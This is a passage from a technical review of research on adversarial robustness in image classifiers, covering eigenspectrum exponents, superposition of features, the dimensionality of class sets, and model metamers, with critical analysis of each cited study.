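When Pospisil and Pillow simulated data with a known exponent, cross-validated PCA consistently underestimated it. They instead estimated averages of powers of the eigenvalues, which can be done without this bias, and fitted a spectrum to them. On the seven mouse recordings, cross-validated PCA gave an average exponent of 1.01, while their method gave the two-part law described earlier, with an average tail exponent of 1.20. Kong and colleagues used cross-validated PCA for their macaque exponent, so it may also be too low.

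The corrected spectrum has more dimensions than a $1/n$ law by one measure and fewer by another. Its participation ratio is 1.68 times as high on average, because about ten leading components have similar variances. But its tail falls faster, so the first 357 components account for 75% of the variance, compared with 902 under a $1/n$ law. The published version, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex*, describes the representation as substantially lower-dimensional than earlier work suggested.

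A tail exponent of 1.2 still satisfies the smoothness theorem if the stimuli have more than ten dimensions, because the theorem requires an exponent above $1 + 2/d$ for $d$-dimensional stimuli. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* reports an intrinsic dimension of about 150 for the responses in the same mouse data. If the stimuli have a similar dimension, the threshold is about 1.01. So the mouse code may well be smooth, but the most striking part of the original claim, that the code is at the limit of smoothness, does not hold.

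Artificial networks don't have this noise problem, but the choice of components to fit still matters. Stringer and colleagues fitted components 11 to 500, and Kong and colleagues fitted 10 to 999. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) uses components 11 to 200 for networks trained on CIFAR-10, because the first ten carry the class means and would dominate the fit. The raw CIFAR-10 images follow a power law almost perfectly over that range, with an exponent of 1.35. Even so, according to the paper, exponents are comparable only when fitted over the same range.

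Leaving the leading components out of the fit can also exclude most of the representation's variance. In Ramesh and colleagues' standard ResNet-18, an exponent fitted from the thirteenth component onwards would describe at most 5% of the variance. An attack might use those directions, but we can't tell from the exponent whether the classifier uses them.

### Cause or correlate?

The evidence suggests that α correlates weakly with robustness, mainly when comparing standard and robust networks of the same architecture. α can't determine robustness by itself, because two classifiers can share a representation and still differ greatly in robustness. In the two-number example, the classifiers with weights (1, 20) and (1, 0) use the same inputs and therefore have the same eigenvalues, but only the second is robust.

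*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) makes a similar point for inputs with a power-law spectrum. In its example, the true label depends on the direction with the most variance, and the classifiers being compared are equally aligned with it. Faster decay makes every classifier harder to attack. But at any given decay rate, a classifier that puts its remaining weight on low-variance directions is more vulnerable than one that puts it on high-variance directions.

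In that model, α affects robustness when everything else is fixed. The experiments on trained networks don't isolate α in this way, because a penalty on the spectrum also changes the weights, the gradients and the features the network learns. They show that some spectral penalties can improve robustness in small networks, but not that the exponent is the reason, and their results are inconsistent about which exponent is best.

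## Does robust training reduce the overlap between features?

A dimension count based on the eigenspectrum can't exceed the number of neurons in a layer. But a layer can represent more features than it has neurons if their directions are not all perpendicular. Researchers call this **superposition**. Features with overlapping directions interfere with each other, which might make a network easier to attack. If so, adversarial training should reduce the overlap.

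In this literature, a feature is a property of the input, such as a curve or a floppy ear, that a layer represents as a direction. Ilyas and colleagues use a broader definition, which covers any function of the image.

### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied a network small enough to inspect completely. Its input $x$ is a list of feature values. Each value is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise lies between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into fewer numbers, $h$, and tries to reconstruct it:

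$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and $b$ is a learned bias. Each column of $W$ is the direction of one feature. With five features and two hidden dimensions, the network represents only the two most important features if all five are usually active. If the features are sparse, it represents all five, with neighboring directions about 72° apart.

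Suppose that the directions have length 1. Before the bias and the ReLU, the network's reading of the first feature is

$$x_1 + 0.31\,x_2 - 0.81\,x_3 - 0.81\,x_4 + 0.31\,x_5$$

The last four terms are **interference**. They cause little error on ordinary inputs, where few features are active at once. If only $x_3$ is active, the reading is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. If only $x_2$ is active, the reading is at most 0.31, which a negative bias can cancel.

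An attacker can change all five inputs together. The best ℓ2 perturbation of size ε is proportional to the coefficients above, and it moves the reading by

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{1 + 2(0.31)^2 + 2(0.81)^2} = \sqrt{2.5}\,\varepsilon \approx 1.58\,\varepsilon$$

If the directions were perpendicular, a perturbation of the same size would move the reading by only ε. When $n$ features are spread evenly over $m$ dimensions, that shift is multiplied by $\sqrt{n/m}$, which is $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24, for 100 features in 20 dimensions.

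Most of the increase in the five-feature case comes from the attack lowering $x_3$ and $x_4$. These are usually zero, so lowering them makes them negative, which never happens in the training data. If the inputs had to stay at or above zero, the factor for an input with no active features would be only 1.09.

Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability to attacks of up to 10% of the average input's length more than tripled as superposition formed. It closely followed the number of features per dimension. In a brief test, adversarial training reduced superposition, but eliminating it required training on attacks of 80% of the input's length. They were hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

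### Adversarial training in toy networks

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They trained 30 toy networks with 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions, varying the sparsity from 0 to 0.9. They measured features per dimension by dividing the sum of the squared weights by the number of hidden dimensions, which works if the direction of every represented feature has a length close to 1.

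Sparser inputs led to more features per dimension and greater vulnerability, except for a dip at the sparsity where features form pairs with exactly opposite directions. Features per dimension and vulnerability had a correlation of about 0.99 under the attack Elhage and colleagues used.

Changing the sparsity also changes the test data, although Gorton and Lewis argue that this should weaken the trend rather than create it. Their second experiment avoids this problem by comparing standard and adversarially trained networks at the same sparsity. Adversarial training lowered both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. In one pair of networks that they examined closely, the average interference between features was about twice as large in the standard network.

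The robust networks often resisted attacks better than their number of features per dimension would predict. Gorton and Lewis suggest that some arrangements of features are easier to attack than others, even when the total amount of superposition is the same.

Their measure also falls if the directions get shorter but the angles between them stay the same. If all five directions in the earlier example became 10% shorter, features per dimension would fall from 2.5 to 2.03, although the network would still represent the same five features. Gorton and Lewis found "strikingly similar" arrangements in robust and standard networks, so shorter directions may account for part of the reduction.

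### Sparse autoencoders on ImageNet networks

In a real image classifier, nobody knows the true features, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder. This is an auxiliary network that approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Gorton and Lewis trained autoencoders on ImageNet ResNet-18s with ℓ2 training budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. The dictionaries had eight times as many directions as the layer had dimensions, and the autoencoders could use only 8, 16 or 32 of them at a time. (The paper gives layer widths of 256 to 2,048, which are those of a ResNet-50, so one of these details is probably wrong.)

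At each of the three limits, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks with less error. Gorton and Lewis take this as evidence of less superposition and say they have no other hypothesis for the lower error.

Adversarial training could also lower the reconstruction error by reducing the number of features active at a time. Suppose a layer has 512 neurons and 512 perpendicular features, so there is no superposition. If an image activates 20 equally strong features, an autoencoder that has learned exactly those 512 features but can use only 8 at a time loses 60% of the squared activation. If adversarial training reduced the number of active features to 8, the error would fall to zero, even though the features never overlapped. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also say in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that untested confounds limit what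 the reconstruction error shows.

Gorton and Lewis also counted how many dictionary features were active on clean and attacked images:

| Layer | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

They suggest that PGD exploits interference that builds up from layer to layer, which would explain the jump in the last stage. But an autoencoder may need more dictionary features for any activation unlike those it was trained on, even if the network's own features don't overlap.

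### Counting features by entropy

Bereska and colleagues expected adversarial training to reduce superposition everywhere, but found that it sometimes increased it. They also trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer, but they measured how evenly the network uses the dictionary. The number of effective features, $F$, is the exponential of an entropy, like the effective rank, but it uses each dictionary feature's share of the total activation instead of each principal component's share of the variance. $F$ can therefore exceed the number of neurons, $N$. They define superposition as $F/N$ and consider features to be in superposition when this ratio exceeds 1. In toy networks where the true value was known, the estimate had a correlation of 0.94 with it.

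They then trained networks with PGD on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The effect on $F$ depended on the task and the size of the network:

- With two classes, the count rose to as much as twice that of a standard network.
- With ten classes, it fell by up to 60%, mostly in early layers.
- In networks with one hidden layer, it fell when the layer was narrow (8 units) and rose when it was wide (512 units).
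- In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it fell by up to 50% in the early layers but rose up to fourfold in the deep ones. The rise disappeared when they made the network a quarter as wide.

Bereska and colleagues explain this by the ratio of the task's demands to the network's capacity. A network with spare capacity can add features that help it resist attacks, but otherwise it has to give some features up. They don't measure this ratio independently, so it is hard to predict whether a new network will gain or lose features. Some results also don't fit the explanation, such as feature counts that rise under moderate adversarial training and fall under stronger training.

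Overlap may not have increased despite the fourfold rise in effective features. The paper reports these counts only relative to the standard network, so they don't show whether features outnumber neurons. A layer with 512 neurons could go from 100 effective features to 400 and still represent each one in its own perpendicular direction.

The autoencoder's settings could also affect the comparison. Its training loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a fixed penalty on the total activation of dictionary features. Doubling all of a layer's activations has the same effect as halving the penalty, and Bereska and colleagues found in another experiment that a weak penalty inflates the count. If adversarial training makes the activations in deep layers larger, that alone could raise the count. Gorton and Lewis rescaled each network's activations to avoid this problem, but the settings Bereska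 and colleagues list include no such step.

### Do the two results conflict?

Both studies used ResNet-18s and sparse autoencoders, but little else was the same.

| | Gorton and Lewis | Bereska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | CIFAR-10, 10 classes |
| Autoencoder | At most 8, 16 or 32 active features | Penalty on total activation |
| Measure | Reconstruction error | Effective number of features |
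| Images measured | Clean | Clean and attacked |
| Result in robust networks | Lower error | Fewer features in early layers, more in deep ones |

Reconstruction error and entropy can move in opposite directions because the error depends on how many features each image needs, while the entropy depends on how many the network uses over the whole dataset. For example, one network might have 10 features and another 100, with each image activating exactly one feature and all features equally common. An autoencoder with one active feature per image can reconstruct both networks' activations perfectly, but the effective feature counts are 10 and 100. A robust network could therefore use a wider range of features overall but fewer for each image.

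The datasets could also explain the difference. ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes as CIFAR-10, so a ResNet-18 has less capacity to spare on it. Bereska and colleagues' explanation would then predict fewer features after adversarial training, in agreement with Gorton and Lewis. Researchers would need to apply both measures to the same networks, layer by layer, to find out, though neither measure would directly show the angles between the features.

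### Which features does a robust toy network drop?

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition by making a network abandon its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to fit into the same space. The experiments use Gorton and Lewis's toy network, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, at four sparsity levels between 0.78 and 0.90.

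To test the idea, Elimadi labelled 30 features robust and the other 70 non-robust, then multiplied the robust features' values by 6.0 and the non-robust features' values by 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at every sparsity, while the standard network dropped no features at the two highest sparsities.

The amplitudes make this result almost inevitable. At a sparsity of 0.90, an average input has about three active robust features with values near 5.7 and seven active non-robust ones with values near 0.19. Its length is about 9.4, nearly all of it from the robust features. The attack budget is 10% of the average length, or about 0.94, so an attacker can set all seven active non-robust features to zero with a perturbation of length $\sqrt{7} \times 0.19 = 0.50$, but removing even one active robust feature takes a perturbation of at least 5.4.

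Omitting the non-robust features also adds very little to the loss. The loss is the squared error, so omitting a robust feature adds $(6.0/0.2)^2 = 900$ times as much as omitting a non-robust one. Omitting all 70 non-robust features adds less than a tenth as much as omitting a single robust one.

Still, the small amplitude alone doesn't make a network drop these features, because the standard network kept all 70 at the two highest sparsities. It may not have represented them well, though, because Elimadi counts a feature as represented if its direction has a length of at least 0.01. The network multiplies by that direction twice, once to compress the input and once to reconstruct it, so a feature at the threshold contributes only one ten-thousandth of its value to its own reconstruction.

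In a more informative experiment earlier in the same paper, all 100 features had the same distribution, so none was less robust than the others. The adversarially trained network still dropped more features than the standard one at all four sparsities. Elimadi attributes this to distinct classes of features, but the data contained no such classes. A simpler explanation is that dropping some features reduces interference among the rest. The result also shows that adversarial training does more than slightly shorten every direction.

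Elimadi chose the four sparsities because the effect was consistent there. At sparsities of 0.7 or below, both kinds of network dropped most features, and at 0.98 or above, both kept all of them. The paper also reports that the dropped features interfered more than the kept ones. Those figures are hard to interpret because the printed formula compares the 20 hidden dimensions with each other, not the 100 features.

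### A rival to the feature account, or a complement?

The feature account and the superposition account can both be true, because the first concerns which patterns in the data predict the label and the second concerns how a network stores them. In the five-feature example, the network's reading of the first feature is a function of the whole input, so it also counts as a feature under Ilyas and colleagues' definition. Overlap makes this reading easier to change, even though the data are the same. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) argue on these grounds in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that the same feature can be robust in one arrangement and brittle in another.

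A classifier can be vulnerable without superposition. The two-number classifier from earlier has two features and two dimensions, with no overlap, yet an attack lowers its accuracy from 98.7% to 33%. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

They showed this in a toy classifier whose input contains evidence for several classes and whose correct label is the class with the most evidence. The network passes this evidence through a few hidden dimensions. When there were as many dimensions as classes, the network represented the classes as perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks changed its answer without also changing the correct label.

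With two dimensions, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. Part of this drop may come from having more classes, since robust accuracy was also lower (92.0%) with five classes in five dimensions, where features don't need to overlap.

The same experiments may explain why attacks transfer. When the inputs were uncorrelated, networks with different random starting weights arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. Strong correlations in the inputs led to nearly the same arrangement each time, and 98% transferred.

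Overlap between features could connect superposition to the experiments with relabelled images. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a perturbation contains useful features that overlap with the target, so a new network can learn from it. By the same reasoning, Nakkiran's adversarial examples, which don't transfer to other networks, might exploit overlaps that exist in only one network. Nobody has tested either idea by measuring the overlaps in the networks involved.

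Stevinson and colleagues varied the overlap in image classifiers, but only between the class directions in the final layer. They trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output. In the table, overlap is the average absolute cosine between two class directions, and the attack is PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. The last column is the correlation between the changes an attack causes in the logits of classes other than the original and the target, and the changes predicted from the overlaps.

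| Width of the narrow layer | Overlap | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 0.16 |

The high correlations show that the overlaps influence how an attack affects the other classes. Some of this follows from the architecture, because each logit is a weighted sum of the narrow layer's activations, and with only two dimensions, there are few directions in which an attack can move those activations.

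The overlaps don't explain how vulnerable these networks are. Widening the layer from 2 to 10 dimensions reduced the overlap to a fifth of its earlier value, close to the 0.11 of ten equally spaced class directions under neural collapse, but robust accuracy rose by only about two points. Of the images that each network labelled correctly without an attack, the share it still labelled correctly under attack fell from 20% to 15%. Stevinson and colleagues cite the flat robust accuracy as evidence that limited capacity is not the cause of the vulnerability. It is equally good evidence that overlap between class directions is not the main cause in these networks, though overlap between features in earlier layers could be.

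## How many dimensions does the set of images assigned to a class fill?

Salvatore and colleagues call the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to one class a **perceptual manifold**. The set for "cat" contains photographs of cats, but also any noise image that the network confidently labels "cat". The set lies in pixel space rather than in a hidden layer, so for CIFAR-10 it can have up to 3,072 dimensions.

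Salvatore and colleagues propose that networks are easy to fool because the set of images they assign to each class has far too many dimensions. A set that extends in almost every direction comes close to almost every image, so a small change can move a picture of a dog into the cat set.

### Climbing from noise into a class

Nobody can list every image in such a set, so Salvatore and colleagues collect samples from it:

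1. Start from an image of uniform random noise.
2. Compute the gradient of the log-probability of the target class with respect to the pixels.
3. Move the pixels a small step along the gradient and clip them to the valid range.
4. Repeat until the probability of the class reaches 0.9, then keep the image.

The participation ratio and the TwoNN estimate of intrinsic dimension were computed for each class from a million images assigned to it. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060, compared with about 10 for natural photographs of one class.

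They call this gap "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. A cube with sides of length 2 has a volume of 8 in three dimensions and 1,024 in ten. If the comparison is fair, a network confidently classifies exponentially more images as cats than a person does.

### The trend across networks

Salvatore and colleagues repeated the measurement on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. Networks with higher robust accuracy had class sets with fewer dimensions by both measures, although nobody had trained the networks to reduce the number of dimensions. The table shows four of the 18 networks.

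| Robust accuracy (ℓ∞, 8/255) | Participation ratio | What the samples look like |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | About 3,060 | Noise |
| 43.21% | 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | Noise |
| 60.04% | About 300 for dog and horse | Dog and horse recognisable |
| 71.07% | 80 (deer), 133 (dog), 140 (horse) | Deer, dog and horse recognisable |

The second network gained 43 points of robust accuracy while the set of images it classified as frogs kept nearly all its dimensions, so robust accuracy can rise without a comparable fall in dimension. The most robust networks still averaged a participation ratio of about 250, and their leading directions of variation were barely closer to those of natural photographs than random directions are.

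On ImageNet, where an image has 150,528 values, the class sets of a standard ResNet-50 had a participation ratio above 130,000, compared with about 20 for photographs. More robust networks again had lower ratios, and images sampled from their class sets began to show textures and parts of objects.

For the image–text model CLIP, the figure was about 135,000 dimensions. The images it matched to "a photo of a bedroom" looked like noise, as did the images it matched with high confidence to a string of random letters.

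### Why more dimensions could bring a set closer

The geometric argument starts with the distance between two random images. If every pixel value is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the squared difference between two values averages 1/6. The expected squared distance between two images with $D$ values each is therefore $D/6$, or 512 for CIFAR-10, where $D = 3072$.

Now replace the second image with a flat, filled ellipsoid that extends in $d$ of the $D$ directions. From its centre, we can move within the ellipsoid to cancel the difference along those $d$ directions, as long as it is wide enough. Only the other $D - d$ directions still contribute. If the ellipsoid is too narrow, some distance remains inside its own directions as well. Salvatore and colleagues approximate the total as

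$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \left(\max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right\}\right)^2$$

where $R$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. For a wide ellipsoid, the second term is zero:

| Dimensions of the set | Expected squared distance from a random image |
|---|---|
| 10 | 510 |
| 250 | 470 |
| 2,772 | 50 |
| 3,060 | 2 |

The measurements follow the same general pattern. The average squared distance from a noise image to the sample that gradient ascent reached from it was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional sets and fell towards zero for the highest. These distances are upper bounds, because gradient ascent may miss the nearest point. Even so, 600 is more than the formula's maximum of 512, so the formula is at best a rough guide.

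The formula also suggests that the remaining gap in dimension between the most robust networks and photographs has little effect on distance. Going from 3,060 dimensions to 250 raises the squared distance from 2 to 470, but going from 250 to 10 adds only 40. If this distance determined robustness, the most robust networks would already have nearly all the protection a low dimension can give, but attacks still fool them on more than a quarter of test images.

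Those attacks also cover far less distance. A squared distance of 600 is an ℓ2 length of about 24, whereas a perturbation within the usual ℓ∞ budget is at most 1.74 long. Salvatore and colleagues found that starting from photographs instead of noise shortens the distances only slightly. But the average distance to a 90% confident example is a different quantity from the distance an attack must cover. An attack needs to reach only the nearest of nine other classes, with any confidence that beats the correct one, and it succeeds on the images that lie closest to a boundary.

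A set's width matters as much as its dimension. A ball of radius 1 that extends in all 3,072 directions has the maximum participation ratio, because that measure ignores scale. By the formula, its squared distance from a random image is $(22.6 - 1)^2$, or about 468, almost the same as for a wide set with 250 dimensions. The ball also fills only a tiny part of pixel space. To show that networks accept exponentially more images than people do, researchers would also need to measure the sets' widths or volumes.

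### How much of the dimension is leftover noise?

The starting images are full-dimensional. By the sampling formula from Chun and colleagues given earlier, a million images of uniform noise would have a measured participation ratio of about 3,063, almost identical to the 3,060 measured for the standard network's samples. Those samples also have the flat frequency spectrum of white noise, and their variance in most directions is close to that of the starting noise. The simplest explanation is that the network reached 90% confidence after such small changes to the images that they are still essentially noise.

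In standard networks, a tiny change can turn almost any noise image into a confident "cat". A short climb leaves the noise in place and keeps the participation ratio high, while a long climb overwrites the noise and lowers the ratio. The ratio therefore adds little information beyond the distance, and part of the correlation between dimension and distance comes from the sampling method.

A blogger who repeated the experiment starting from single-colour images got a participation ratio of about 3 and a TwoNN estimate of about 13. The results depend strongly on the starting images, so these numbers are no more correct than the originals.

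The comparison with people has a related problem, because Salvatore and colleagues searched for unusual images that a network accepts but used ordinary photographs for people. A standard network also accepts most cat photographs with high confidence, so the photographs' participation ratio of 10 describes part of the network's cat set too. People can also recognise a cat through a good deal of noise. The same blogger added noise that left the object visible, which raised both estimates for human-recognisable images to about 250, similar to the participation ratio of the most robust networks.

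The confidence threshold may exaggerate the trend. Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, compared 71 robust networks with standard counterparts and found that the robust ones were generally less confident, even on clean images. Salvatore and colleagues used a lower threshold of 0.8 on ImageNet, but robust networks typically have a confidence of only 0.6–0.7 on the ImageNet photographs they classify correctly, so many real photographs of a class fall outside a robust network's set.

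With a fixed confidence threshold, two networks that make identical decisions can have different class sets. Suppose we halve the logits of a two-class network. Every label stays the same, but an image that now reaches 90% confidence would have had 98.8% before, so the class set shrinks and the climb from noise gets longer. Setting each network's threshold to its typical confidence on photographs would be a fairer test.

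Salvatore and colleagues also had to change the search for some networks, mostly the more robust ones, by adding momentum or noise to the climb. They could not complete the search for the horse class on the network at the top of the leaderboard.

### Measuring class sets with random cuts

Fort, Cubuk and colleagues used an earlier method in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (2022), which shares two authors with the 2026 paper. They started from a training image of a different class, rather than from noise, and searched a random flat subspace of dimension $d$ through that image for an image of the target class.

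The method relies on the fact that two flat subspaces generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least $D$, the dimension of the whole space. In three-dimensional space, two planes usually meet, but two lines usually don't. If a subspace needs 60 dimensions to reach 50% confidence in a class, the class set has about $3{,}072 - 60 = 3{,}012$ dimensions. For a standard ResNet on CIFAR-10, every class set had more than 3,000 dimensions. So the high dimension of standard networks' class sets doesn't depend only on starting from noise.

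This measure also depends on the set's width, because it reflects how large the set appears from the starting image. From a typical random image, the ball of radius 1 from earlier would count as having only about 6 dimensions.

However, contrary to the 2026 trend, networks with *higher*-dimensional class sets were more robust to random noise and to corruptions such as blur. Larger training sets and wider networks also gave higher dimensions. Fort and colleagues did not test robustness to attacks, so the two papers don't directly contradict each other, but a low dimension can't be a general sign of a robust network. Applying random cuts to the 18 RobustBench networks would show whether the 2026 trend holds under that measure too.

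### Boundaries around real images

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) found the shortest perturbation that changed the label of each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, then the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next, and random combinations of these directions usually reached another class at a similar distance. Real images therefore have other classes nearby throughout a subspace, not just along a few isolated lines.

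Adversarial training moved the boundaries further away and made them flatter. The training method affected both properties much more than the architecture did. In most cases, adversarial training also increased the number of different classes found near an image. These results fit the idea that robust training pushes other classes away, but 50 directions out of 3,072 are too few to establish the dimension of the whole set of images assigned to a class.

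### Can a network be robust with high-dimensional class sets?

Robustness doesn't always require class sets with about as many dimensions as human concepts, though Salvatore and colleagues conclude that it does. Nakkiran's black and white images are a counterexample. If the robust linear classifier for those images uses average brightness, its "white" set is half of pixel space and extends in every dimension. The classifier is robust because the actual data are far from the boundary.

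For natural photographs, the evidence linking the dimension of a network's class sets to its robustness is a correlation across networks that also differ in training data, architecture and confidence. Nobody has directly lowered that dimension and checked whether robustness improves.

The paper also argues that non-robust features can't explain why robust training compresses the entire set, but the feature account predicts something similar. If a network stops using patterns that a tiny change can add, optimization starting from noise has to change the image more, so less of the full-dimensional noise remains. The lower measured dimension could therefore result from using different features.

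### Model metamers

Images in a class set can produce very different activations in the hidden layers, as long as the network gives them the class label with high confidence. **Model metamers** are images that meet the stricter condition of producing nearly the same activations as a given photograph at a chosen layer, although they may look nothing like it. If a network classifies the photograph with high confidence, it will also give the metamer the same label with high confidence, so metamers are another part of the same class set.

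In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers by a form of representation inversion that starts from noise, and asked people to sort them into 16 categories. For ten standard vision networks, people recognised metamers from the early layers but were close to guessing on those from the last layers. Many of the last-layer metamers looked like noise, but the networks recognised them as easily as the original photographs.

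Adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognise in all five networks that the team first tested, but training on random perturbations of the same size did not. Even after adversarial training, metamers from late layers remained much harder to recognise than photographs.

More robust networks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Across 26 vision networks, robustness and recognisability had a correlation of 0.73, but mostly because adversarially trained networks differed from the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, were about equally robust, yet people recognised one version's metamers much more often. By contrast, Salvatore and colleagues saw recognisable samples only in their more robust networks, but they judged the samples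 by eye and did not test human recognition in an experiment.

When people failed to recognise a network's metamers, other networks usually failed too. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network has its own quirks in which image differences it ignores, and that adversarial training removes some of these quirks. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) tested a related idea by matching the activations of several networks in turn. With groups of convolutional networks, late-layer metamers became recognisable, judged by the labels that networks gave them. Robust transformers produced natural-looking images that networks often failed to recognise.

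Fort and colleagues' random cuts suggest why combining networks helps. When they averaged the predictions of several networks, the set of images assigned to each class had fewer dimensions, roughly as if an image had to lie in every network's set at once. An image that several networks all assign to a class can't depend on the peculiarities of only one of them.

As with class sets, the images found depend on the search method. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a gradient-free search to find images that keep one chosen unit's activation nearly unchanged while changing the representation at a chosen layer as much as possible. When that layer was late in a standard network, other networks recognised these images far more often than they recognised late-layer metamers, even though these images were further from the original photograph. The comparison is indirect, because these images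 have to preserve only one unit's response, whereas a metamer has to match a whole layer. Still, it suggests that some of a network's invariances are less noise-like than its metamers.

### Do robust networks draw the same boundaries as people?

A few recognisable samples don't show that a network and a person would agree on difficult images. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of four robust ImageNet networks confidently disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each network matched people's choices 48.6–51.3% of the time on the pictures made to make it disagree with another network, while the majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice about 86% of the time.

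The average of about 50% follows from the design, because the two networks always disagree and exactly one is right whenever a person chooses one of the two labels. None of the four did clearly better than the others, which is the informative result.

Another 17 robust networks, which were not used to make the pictures, agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures came from a search for disagreements between robust networks, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary photographs.
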